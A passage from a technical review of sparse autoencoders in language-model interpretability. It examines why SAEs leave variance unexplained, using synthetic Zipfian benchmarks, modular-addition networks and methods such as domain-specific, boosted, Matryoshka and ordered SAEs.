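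Few live latents in Gemma Scope have nearly parallel neighbours, which is evidence against tiling on a large scale. But in an SAE that Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, a meaningful fraction of latents were almost parallel to their nearest neighbour. That could be tiling, but it could also be duplication, since the L1 penalty does little to discourage two latents from sharing one direction.

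## Do synthetic Zipfian data reproduce the unexplained part?

Researchers can build artificial activations from features they choose, train SAEs on them, and compare the errors with those of SAEs trained on language model activations. When some features are much rarer than others, the SAEs trained on artificial activations explain most of the variance but miss most of the rare features. But power-law frequencies alone did not reproduce the constant nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found in language model SAEs. The largest benchmark of this kind does not test how the error changes with SAE width.

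### A task with no rare inputs

Modular addition is a useful contrast with language because all its inputs are equally common. A network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, using every training pair at every step.

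The trained network represents each number $n$ by waves of the form $\cos(2\pi kn/113)$ and $\sin(2\pi kn/113)$. Here $k$ is the wave's frequency, which has nothing to do with how often a feature occurs. There are 56 distinct frequencies, and the main network in the study relies on five of them. It combines the waves for the inputs $a$ and $b$ so that the score, or logit, for each possible answer $c$ is approximately

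$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

All five waves peak together at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

With only five fitted coefficients $\alpha_k$, this formula explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits. The other 5 percent made the network slightly worse, since the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ when Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's values. Removing the five key frequencies from the network itself reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. By contrast, removing the part of GPT-4's activations that OpenAI's SAE left unexplained raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

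The contrast does not show that rare inputs cause the difference, because modular addition also has a short exact solution and language does not. Uniform inputs also do not always lead to a compact solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues' transformers use three to eight frequencies, while simpler one-layer networks use every distinct frequency, about half as many as there are possible input numbers.

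*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) fits the same kind of formula to networks that add numbers modulo 31. The formula explains between 42 and 90 percent of the variance in the logits, depending on the learning rule used in training. More than half of the variance can therefore remain unexplained even when no inputs are rare, although this is the error of a formula for the outputs rather than of an SAE.

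The same paper shows that a wrong explanation can account for most of the variance. Networks can solve modular addition by at least two algorithms, nicknamed the clock and the pizza. The formula for each algorithm explains 81 percent of the variance in artificial logits built according to the other.

### What the researcher fixes in advance

Synthetic tests differ in how much the researcher specifies and how much training determines. In the simplest tests, the researcher chooses the features' directions, frequencies and strengths, and a program generates each activation by adding up a random selection of features. The true features are known exactly, but the data contain only the kinds of structure that the researcher thought to include.

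A toy autoencoder is a small network that compresses a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. The researcher sets how often each feature occurs, and training determines the direction that represents it. The toy models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* work this way, and their loss follows a power law under the conditions described earlier. But that loss measures how well the toy network reconstructs its own input, and an SAE trained on the compressed layer could have a quite different error.

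Training a small transformer on artificial text with Zipfian word frequencies also determines which features exist. The model predicts the next token, so it would allow splicing tests. The closest experiment described so far is by Michaud, Liu and colleagues, whose small networks learned 500 subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They too measured the networks' own loss, not the error of an SAE. The SAE results below all come from sampled activations, so they test whether a given mixture of features is hard to recover, but not whether a network trained on Zipfian data would develop that mixture.

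### How SynthSAEBench builds its activations

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has the most elaborate sampled activations, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. For each activation, it draws a normally distributed random number for every feature and turns the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.

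Many features also belong to a hierarchy, as "golden retriever" belongs under "dog". There are 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent, for a total of 10,880 features. A child can be present only if its parent is, at most one child of the same parent can be present, and a stronger parent makes its child stronger. Since these rules make children rarer, the program raises their initial probabilities to compensate. About 34 features remain active on average. The program then multiplies each active feature's direction by a random strength and adds the results.

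The features' directions are random, then briefly adjusted to reduce their overlap. A feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much.

The frequencies are less realistic. Over 16,384 ranks, a power law with the stated exponent of $s = 0.5$ would span a factor of 128, but the firing probabilities span a factor of 800 because the program rescales them to fit chosen limits of 0.4 and 0.0005. The average slope between the first and last ranks is about 0.69.

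The rarest feature in the benchmark has a base probability of one in 2,000, so it would appear about 100,000 times in the 200 million activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use to train each SAE. By contrast, the widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had an even chance of having a latent for a concept that occurred about once in 12 million tokens. The benchmark therefore has no dark matter in Olah's sense, since none of its features are too rare to learn from the available data.

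A longer tail would be possible but slow to sample. With a million features, the program produces about 7,000 activations per second on one GPU. It would have to run for about 20 days to give an SAE 1,000 examples of a feature that occurs once in 12 million activations.

### What SAEs recover from the benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, a quarter as many as there are features. Whether the rescaling is linear or logarithmic, the features beyond rank 4,096 account for about a third of the total base probability. Their strengths are only slightly lower than those of the common features. If we ignore overlap between directions, an SAE that learned exactly the 4,096 most common features would leave somewhat less than a third of the variance unexplained. In this benchmark, missing features could therefore cause an FVU as large as that of many real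 SAEs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plot the explained variance of their SAEs but don't tabulate it. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most. BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit to the average over a batch instead of to each activation, explained about as much as JumpReLU SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained to reconstruct activations well from the first few latents alone, explained relatively little.

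The SAEs ranked differently on how well they recovered features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and scored it as a detector of that feature using F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires). Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, which train on labelled activations, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

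The probes show that the common features can be detected from the activations even though their directions overlap. However, part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a latent counts as firing whenever its value is above zero, while each probe used a threshold tuned for the best F1.

A higher L0 gave better recall but lower precision. An L0 of 25 worked well for most designs, even though 34 features are active on average. This is likely because only about 23 of those 34 are among the 4,096 most common features. An SAE that activated 34 latents would have to use some of them for features it had not learned.

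Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the design and training of SAEs are at fault, not the linear representation hypothesis, since the hypothesis is true of their data by construction. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that SAEs can fail in these ways even if every feature is a single direction. Real activations may contain nonlinear structure that adds to the error, and the benchmark also has no feature manifolds or dense noise.

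### Lower error from the wrong latents

In a matching-pursuit SAE, the encoder chooses latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. These SAEs had low error, but their latents matched the true features poorly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether overlapping directions were responsible by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the other properties of the features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. The other designs explained less of the variance as overlap increased, but matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, while recovering the features less well.

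A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the unexplained part of an activation points in a random direction in 768 dimensions. The best match among 4,096 random latents will have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with it, so subtracting that latent's contribution removes nearly 2 percent of the squared error. Twenty such steps remove about a fifth of the error without identifying any features. With fewer dimensions, the chance matches are closer and each step removes more.

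A lower FVU on a real model is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found missing features, because the encoder may only be making better use of chance overlaps.

Other variations of the benchmark also changed the explained variance without changing how common the features were. Stronger correlations between features increased explained variance for every design except Matryoshka SAEs, while slightly reducing F1, probably because one latent can cover several features that occur together. Both explained variance and F1 fell when the strength of each feature varied much more between activations, which made weak occurrences hard to tell apart from interference. Weak occurrences can therefore add to the unexplained part even for common features.

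Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also lowered all the firing probabilities by the same factor and got much the same result. This did not test a longer tail, because it left the ratio between the firing probabilities of common and rare features unchanged.

### Equal and unequal frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues trained the same SAE designs on features with equal frequencies and on features with unequal frequencies, which tests more directly whether rarity causes the failures. Their activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, of which 20 were active on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so they had enough latents for all the features and enough active latents for the average input.

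In the equal case, every feature had a probability of 0.00625. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 percent of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding three of the 3,200.

In the unequal case, the probabilities ranged from about one in 16 to one in 316,000. They were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a long tail but not a power law. As described earlier, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features in this case, while TopK SAEs recovered 43 percent. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance.

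For TopK SAEs, unequal frequencies clearly made recovery worse. The other designs failed even when frequencies were equal, so a long tail cannot be the only cause. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found a similar difference between designs in a much smaller test with 16 equally common features in 8 dimensions. The mean cosine similarity between latents and features, matched one to one, was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard SAEs.

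The distribution that Korznikov and colleagues chose can also be used to estimate how much of the error comes from missing features. The most common 43 percent of features account for about 98.6 percent of all occurrences. If the TopK SAEs recovered those features, the missing ones hold only about 1.4 percent of the variance, yet the SAEs left 29 percent unexplained. Most of the error must then have come from slightly wrong directions and from an encoder that could not select the right latents. This is plausible because interference between features is severe. With 20 equally strong features active in 100 dimensions, its standard deviation is about 45 percent of one feature's strength.

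For the other three designs, the most common 7 to 9 percent of features account for 50 to 59 percent of occurrences, so by the same calculation the missing features hold 41 to 50 percent of the variance. But these SAEs also left only about 29 percent unexplained, so they must have reconstructed part of the missing features' contributions with latents that matched none of those features. The same FVU can therefore result from quite different failures, and it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the variance of missing features.

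### Varying the Zipf exponent

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, varied the rank exponent directly. They used 50,000 activations in 16 dimensions, with 32 features, three of which were active at a time. They compared standard, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with their own ordered SAE, which extends the Matryoshka SAE by training each latent to be useful when combined with only the latents before it. This encourages the SAE to put common features first.

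At low exponents, where features are nearly equally common, the latents of TopK, Matryoshka and ordered SAEs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the true features. At higher exponents, mean squared error became a poor guide to how well the SAEs recovered the features, because rare features contribute little to it.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose an error that gives each feature equal weight, which they call the frequency-invariant feature reconstruction error. It starts by pairing each true feature $j$ with one latent. It then compares the feature's true contribution to the activation, $c_j$, with the contribution of its latent, $\hat{c}_j$, using only the activations where the feature is present:

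$$r_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|c_j - \hat{c}_j\|^2 \mid j \text{ present}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|c_j\|^2 \mid j \text{ present}\right]}$$

The overall error is the average of $r_j$ over all features. It is 0 if the SAE reconstructs every feature's contribution exactly. A feature scores 1 if its latent never fires, and can score above 1 if its latent fires far too strongly.

Suppose three perpendicular features have strength 1 and are present on 50, 5 and 0.5 percent of tokens. An SAE that reconstructs the first two perfectly and misses the third has a mean squared error of 0.005, which is under 1 percent of the mean squared length of the activations. Its frequency-invariant error is 1/3. The difference can be far larger with a long tail. In the earlier example with a billion features and $s = 1.5$, an ideal SAE with 16,384 latents has an FVU of 0.6 percent but a frequency-invariant error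 of 99.998 percent.

In the sweep, the frequency-invariant error tracked recovery of the true features much better than mean squared error did, across exponents and SAE designs. TopK and ordered SAEs with frequency-invariant errors similar to those of standard SAEs had latents that matched the true features about equally well, despite different mean squared errors. This result partly follows from how the measures are defined, since the frequency-invariant error and the measure of recovery both compare latents with the true features and weight rare and common features equally. Researchers cannot calculate the frequency-invariant error for a language model, because it requires a list of the true features and their strengths.

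The sweep is small, and its rare features are not very rare. At $s = 1$, the weights used to select features differ by a factor of only 32, and the rarest feature would still appear in more than 1,000 of the 50,000 activations, so a lack of examples is not an obvious explanation for poor recovery. A lack of latents cannot explain poor recovery anywhere in the sweep, because the dictionary has one for each feature. A more likely cause is that errors on rare features add little to the loss.

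A larger test by Wang and colleagues used 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and $s = 1.2$. The average cosine similarity to the true features was 0.48 for TopK SAEs and 0.81 for ordered SAEs, so the data contained enough information to recover more than the TopK SAEs did. Ordered SAEs also had less than a third of the TopK SAEs' reconstruction error, which surprised Wang and colleagues. In the sweep over exponents, however, ordered SAEs had a higher error than TopK and standard SAEs.

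### Random directions and the constant nonlinear error

None of these experiments split the error into linear and nonlinear parts. Engels and colleagues did, for a power-law mixture of 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. They imitated an SAE by leaving some of the vectors out of the sum, rather than training one, and used a linear map of the activation to predict the part left out.

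They had expected the reconstruction and the linear prediction together to explain the same share of the variance no matter how many vectors they left out. On data built from a real SAE's latents, the plot was a horizontal line, as it was for real SAEs at the middle layers. With random vectors, the plot was a parabola. The share explained was lowest when they left out a medium number of vectors, even though they had added no noise.

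The earlier formula for nonlinear error, $f(1-f)$, explains this shape. It applies when the missing features, with a share $f$ of the variance, lie in the same directions as the learned ones. The error is zero when nothing is missing and when everything is missing, since in the latter case the linear map can copy the activation. It peaks at 25 percent when $f = 0.5$. With 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, every direction contains a mixture of many features, so the assumption is roughly correct, except perhaps for the few most common features.

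A power law of feature frequencies changes how quickly $f$ falls as an SAE learns more features, but it does not make $f(1-f)$ constant. For the nonlinear error to stay constant, the missing features would have to lie in directions that the learned features use little, or another part of the error would have to compensate.

The learned latents apparently lie in largely separate directions, because a linear map could separate the masked latents from the rest. Engels and colleagues note that random vectors are known to be poor substitutes for real activations in other tests too. But the experiment with learned latents does not show why real SAEs have a constant nonlinear error either. The size of the nonlinear error in that experiment depended on how much noise they had added to the SAE's output.

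The random-vector test is a limited test of Zipfian data because leaving vectors out does not reproduce the errors of an SAE trained on the mixture. Such an SAE might also learn mixed latents instead of leaving rare features out completely. A fairer test would train SAEs of several widths on the mixture and split their actual errors. SynthSAEBench could supply suitable activations, but its random directions would probably produce the same parabola unless the hierarchy or the SAEs' errors change it.

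### Comparison with real SAEs

In the table below, "untested" means only that none of the synthetic experiments described here tested the finding.

| Finding in real SAEs | Closest synthetic test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls slowly as the SAE gets wider | SAEs on sampled activations, at one width for each set of features | Untested |
| Nonlinear error stays constant with width at some middle layers | Power-law sum of random vectors | Not reproduced |
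| A linear map predicts part of the error | Sums of a real SAE's latents, some of them masked | Reproduced |
| The activation predicts the size of the error | Calculations for perpendicular features | Untested |
| Splicing in the reconstruction raises the model's loss | None | Untested |
| Latents detect features less well than trained probes | SynthSAEBench | Reproduced |
| SAEs learn common features and miss rare ones | Features with unequal frequencies | Reproduced |

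The linear prediction worked on data whose feature frequencies and directions came from a real SAE, so the result does not show that Zipfian frequencies are the cause. The calculations of the error's size assume that features are sparse and nearly perpendicular, but not that their frequencies follow a power law. Slow scaling is easier to derive from Zipfian frequencies, as the sums over missing features showed, but those sums assume an ideal SAE. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained were far from ideal, so their error could follow a different curve at other widths.

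Sampled activations can show that an SAE has missed a rare feature, but no later layers use them, so they cannot show a loss gap or whether a model would have made a worse prediction without that feature.

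## Which methods recover more of what is missing?

Training an SAE on text from one domain can reduce the unexplained variance in that domain by between a sixth and a half, compared with a general SAE. Methods that target other causes of error have smaller or less certain benefits, and some find better features but reconstruct activations less accurately. Other approaches don't learn a dictionary of activations, so they have no reconstruction error, but they leave other things unexplained.

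### Text in which rare features are common

Suppose a feature occurs on one token in 100 million in ordinary text and is 1,000 times as common in a selected corpus. An SAE has to train on 10 billion tokens of ordinary text to get 100 examples, but on only 10 million tokens of the selected corpus. Training on the selected corpus also reduces the number of latents needed. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE with $N$ live latents had an even chance of including one for a concept with a frequency of roughly $1/N$. By that rule, an even chance of including this feature requires about 100 million live latents with ordinary text and about 100,000 with the selected corpus.

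If the selected corpus comes from ordinary text, someone still has to search 10 billion tokens to find the 100 examples. But searching a token takes much less compute than running a language model on it and training an SAE on the resulting activations.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, automated this selection. They use "dark matter" in roughly Olah's sense, for concepts too rare for a general SAE to learn. A retrieval system used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to find 13.9 million related tokens in a general web corpus. They then fine-tuned an existing 16,384-latent SAE for Google's Gemma 2B on this text. At a given L0, splicing in the specialised SAE raised the model's loss on physics papers less than splicing in an SAE fine-tuned on the whole corpus. Selecting text by meaning worked better than by keywords. Training repeatedly on the initial physics papers improved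 results on similar papers but worsened them on physics text in another format.

A second experiment used a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses in short biographies. Its training examples were all male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Muhamed and colleagues removed the latents that affected its use of gender, then measured its accuracy on the combination of gender and profession that it classified worst, out of the four possible. Accuracy was 76.0 percent with general SAEs and 88.5 percent with specialised ones. After they retrained the classifier, the two were almost equal, at 89.0 and 89.5 percent. But when they cut the dictionaries to an eighth of their width, the specialised SAEs were still far ahead after retraining, at 88.5 percent against 57.1. Specialisation seems to help most when the general dictionary lacks the relevant latents.

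Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that tokens with large errors count for more. If $L_j$ is the ordinary SAE loss on token $j$ in a batch of $n$ tokens, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,t L_j}\right)$$

A small $t$ gives the ordinary average, and a large $t$ gives the loss on the worst token. With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, while the tilted loss at $t = 1$ is 3.7, and the token with the loss of 5 determines 95 percent of the training signal instead of 25 percent. On a tiny model trained on children's stories, tilting reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. Tilting also adds computation and can make training unstable. A large error does not always come from a rare feature, so tilting could lead latents to represent noise or massive activations.

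O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google had trained on at least 80 times as many tokens. The linear part of the error also shrank. But about 94 percent of the examples came from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and all had the same layout. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning this layout rather than rare medical features.

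O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, partly on the evidence that its remaining error is mostly nonlinear. That inference is weak, because the error is also mostly nonlinear when the SAE misses features that share their directions with learned ones and make up only a small share of the variance.

### A second SAE for the error

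Fine-tuning an SAE on a new domain can damage the latents it already has. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by freezing the general SAE and training a second one to predict its error, $x - \hat{x}$, on text from the domain. At run time they add the two outputs. The second SAE has no constant offset, so it adds nothing when none of its latents are active.

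Each second SAE had 1,024 latents, trained on a billion tokens, and added about five active latents per token to the roughly 50 of the general SAE. The FVU fell as follows:

| Text | Qwen 2.5 7B, general SAE | With second SAE | Llama 3.1 8B, general SAE | With second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Russian | 54.5% | 27.5% | 34.3% | 28.7% |
| UN debates | 30.7% | 22.6% | 33.2% | 24.4% |

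The extra active latents alone cannot explain such gains. Under OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, raising L0 from 47 to 52 at a width of 131,072 lowers the FVU by less than 2 percent of its value. The spliced model's loss also fell, for example from 4.72 to 2.06 nats for Qwen on Russian text. On ordinary text, the second SAEs changed the results by less than 1 percent.

On ordinary text, the general SAEs leave 28 percent of the variance unexplained for Qwen and 33 percent for Llama. The second SAEs thus reduce the unexplained variance in unfamiliar domains to about the level of familiar text, or somewhat lower, but a large share is still unexplained. They also recover few very rare features. With five of 1,024 latents active at a time, an average latent fires on one token in 200 of its domain, so most of these latents must represent things that are common in chemistry or Russian and rare elsewhere.

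Koriagin and colleagues also tried adding 1,024 new latents to the general SAE and training only those. On UN debates this explained just as much variance, but with three more active latents per token. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training new latents on the domain, and little from putting them in a separate SAE. Fine-tuning the whole SAE reduced the FVU on UN debates to 15 percent but raised it on ordinary text from 28 to 48.5 percent.

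*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea to a chain of SAEs, each trained on the error left by the previous ones. The SAEs have to run in sequence, in training and in use. A chain can lower the error without finding missing features. If the first SAE's reconstructions are 10 percent too short, its error contains a tenth of every feature it has learned, and the next SAE may learn those features again. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiment, the new latents resembled existing ones less than the latents from competing methods did, which suggests that such repetition was limited there.

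### Keeping latents alive

More live latents would help with rare features only if they learned something new. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trace dead latents to overlapping dictionary directions. When two latents point in nearly the same direction, a small change in the activation can switch the best sparse code from one to the other. A single-layer encoder follows these jumps poorly. Latents that it stops selecting get no training signal and die, which they call feature starvation.

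Their remedy adds a squared penalty and gives each latent its own L1 weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i |f_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i f_i^2$$

The squared penalty makes the best code change smoothly. If two identical latents could each represent a feature of strength 1, the penalty is $\lambda_2$ when only one is used and $\lambda_2/2$ when both are used at strength 0.5. Both latents then stay alive, but they represent the same feature.

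The weight $w_i$ is the square root of a reference value divided by the latent's own average value, and is kept between 0.01 and 10. The reference value is the average for the most active 5 percent of latents. Because the averages include tokens on which a latent is off, a latent that fires a hundredth as often as the reference latents, at equal strength, already has the maximum weight of 10. This helps to suppress spurious latents, but it also penalises latents for rare features. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of latents to stronger penalties on highly active ones, but their formula gives those latents weaker penalties. The squared penalty is a more plausible cause.

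They tested the method on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and about 400 million training tokens:

| Approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, new method | FVU, TopK | FVU, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88% | 55% | 50% | 80% |
| 64 | 80% | 45% | 42% | 60% |
| 128 | 80% | 39% | 34% | 53% |

At an L0 of about 128, the new SAE has three times as many live latents but leaves over 50 percent more variance unexplained. Chaudhry and colleagues see this as a different trade-off that favours using the whole dictionary. The result is not evidence that the revived latents represent missing features. The TopK SAEs were also trained without the usual loss term for reviving dead latents. OpenAI used that term and a matched initialisation, and only 7 percent of latents were dead in an SAE more than a hundred times as wide.

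On synthetic data with strongly overlapping directions, at an L0 of about 32, the method reduced dead latents from 96.5 to 41 percent and the FVU from 45 to 34 percent. Directions in real activations may overlap less, or in different ways.

### A channel for dense signals

If part of the activation is dense, one could let a small linear map carry it and leave the rest to the sparse code:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j d_j + UVx$$

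The matrix $V$ compresses the activation to $r$ numbers, and $U$ turns them back into a vector. These numbers are active on every token and carry no sparsity penalty.

The simplified model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* shows why a sparse code needs such help. It spreads a fixed amount of variation over many directions, so each direction has less variation as the number of directions grows. In the earlier example, a sparse code captured 26 percent of the variation when a squared length of 100 was spread over 400 directions. If the same variation is spread over 1,600 directions, each has a standard deviation of 0.25, and a code that activates a latent only above 1 captures about 0.1 percent.

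If variation is spread evenly over 400 directions, a dense channel of rank 100 would capture a quarter of it, about as much as the sparse code does with 18 active latents. The channel is therefore inefficient in this case. It works much better if a few directions hold most of the dense variance. Delisle and Tan treated the first principal component separately, which amounted to a channel of rank 1. This substantially reduced the error in the other directions in only one of their models.

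The rank has to stay low, because with as many channels as dimensions, $UV$ can copy the activation and bring the FVU to zero without any sparse code. Even a low-rank channel tends to take over common, strong features, since they account for much of the variance. Existing SAEs already devote some latents to dense signals, and Sun and colleagues identified the roles of some of them. A channel could hide such roles in a block of unlabelled numbers, so its contribution would count as reconstructed but not as explained.

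### Matryoshka and ordered SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs address latents that mix features. They divide the dictionary into nested groups, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and so on, and require each group to reconstruct the activation by itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\|x - \hat{x}_{1:\ell}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:\ell}$ uses only the first $\ell$ latents, and $p(\ell)$ is the weight of that group.

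This discourages absorption, as when the latent for the word *short* includes the "starts with S" direction and the "starts with S" latent stays off. Suppose the two features are perpendicular, each with strength 1, and a small group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the one for *short*. On this word, the small group has a squared error of 2 if the "starts with S" latent stays off and 1 if it fires. With equal weight on the small group and the full dictionary, absorption adds 0.5 to the loss, so training favors it only if having one fewer active latent reduces the loss by more than that.

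But each small group acts as a narrow SAE, and hedging is worse in narrow SAEs, so Matryoshka training may reduce absorption and increase hedging. In SynthSAEBench, the reduction in absorption outweighed the added hedging for feature recovery, since Matryoshka SAEs detected the true features best, though they explained relatively little variance.

Wang and colleagues train ordered SAEs, in which every latent is the end of its own group. They prove that this method recovers the true features exactly, in order of frequency, if the data contain no noise, every activation has a unique sparse code, and training finds the best possible solution. The proof also allows the encoder to be any function, whereas the encoder of a real SAE has a single layer.

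Ordering makes rare features harder to train, because the last latents appear in the fewest groups. On toy data, Wang and colleagues compensated by freezing the early latents one at a time while training the rest, but they did not do this on language models. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 4,096 latents, ordered SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than Matryoshka SAEs. The first latents of the ordered SAEs were more similar across random seeds, but average similarity over the whole dictionary was lower, so the gain was limited to the more common features.

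A lower FVU isn't enough to judge these methods. On synthetic data, matching-pursuit SAEs reduced the error but recovered features poorly, and end-to-end SAEs preserve a language model's predictions despite a large reconstruction error. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four SAE designs on three language models, with 5 million to 500 million training tokens. Reconstruction often came close to its final level with much less than the full data, but the share of latents that reappeared in another SAE kept growing. Stopping training when the FVU levelled off would therefore produce a less reproducible dictionary.

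*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) adds masking to SAE training so that latents rely less on spurious correlations. This also had a modest practical benefit for Pythia-160M, where probes on a few latents became about 2 percentage points more accurate.

### Circuits made of neurons

An MLP expands its input into a longer list of numbers (its neurons), applies a nonlinear function, and then compresses the result into its output. Because neurons are parts of the model itself, a circuit made of them needs no reconstruction and has no error nodes.

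Earlier comparisons found that circuits of neurons were far larger than circuits of SAE latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to those studies using the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a meaning that output coordinates need not have. On sentences that test subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

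The researchers closed the remaining gap to SAEs by estimating each neuron's effect differently. The new method treats attention patterns, normalisation and the nonlinear part of each neuron as fixed for a given input, so one backward pass through the model is enough. With this method, keeping only about 200 neurons active almost fully preserved the model's preference for the right verb form, and removing them almost eliminated it. They ran these tests on the unmodified model, without the error nodes that the SAE circuits in the comparison could include.

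Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. They found 257 important neurons and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group did not. For most of the 50 questions, they could switch the answer from the capital to the state by changing a single neuron.

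The meaning of the neurons remains unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A neuron can respond to several unrelated features, so a one-line description may cover only part of its activity. The 23 neurons with clear descriptions are less than a tenth of the circuit. The analysis also leaves out attention, since the circuit's nodes are all MLP neurons. Using the neuron basis removes the reconstruction error, but rare features are still hard to find because a feature in superposition may involve many neurons that mostly respond to other features.

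### Sparse weights and parameter decomposition

Arora and colleagues mention the more drastic alternative of training the language model itself with sparse weights. If nearly all weights are zero, each neuron takes input from only a few others, and researchers can trace a computation by following the remaining connections. This approach doesn't require training a dictionary afterwards to reconstruct activations.

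But the result explains the sparse model, not the dense one that people already use. Restricting the weights also limits what a model of a given size can compute. If a model learns common patterns first, a sparse model may never learn the rarest features. Its circuits could then be complete even though it lacks the features that an SAE misses in a dense model.

Parameter decomposition starts from an existing model and splits its weights instead of its activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

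$$W = \sum_c P_c$$

and looks for components of which only a few matter on any one input. Ideally, each corresponds to one mechanism, such as recalling a particular fact. The components can add up to the original weights exactly, so no part of the model is left out of the sum.

Explaining a particular output with only a few components reintroduces an error. Suppose that 100 supposedly inactive components each pick up 3.6 percent of the active feature, as random directions in 768 dimensions typically would, and that their outputs are perpendicular to one another. Together they add a vector 36 percent as long as the active component's output ($\sqrt{100} \times 0.036$). Leaving them out changes the result by that amount, unless later layers are insensitive to the change.

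Rare mechanisms remain a problem too. A method that uses examples to learn which components belong together needs examples of each mechanism, just as an SAE does. If a mechanism operates on one token in a billion, its weights are still included in the sum of components, but a component may mix them with something else.

### Discovering unknown concepts

An incomplete dictionary can still help researchers find things that nobody thought to look for. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions a basketball player or steering a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Probes, prompts and fine-tuning do these jobs directly. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025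 that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

In other tasks, the goal is to identify the concept itself. To find out what makes people click on news headlines, one study trained an SAE on vector representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions gave more statistically significant hypotheses than several methods without SAEs. In another study, latents showed that a model had represented "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began to write the second line of a couplet.

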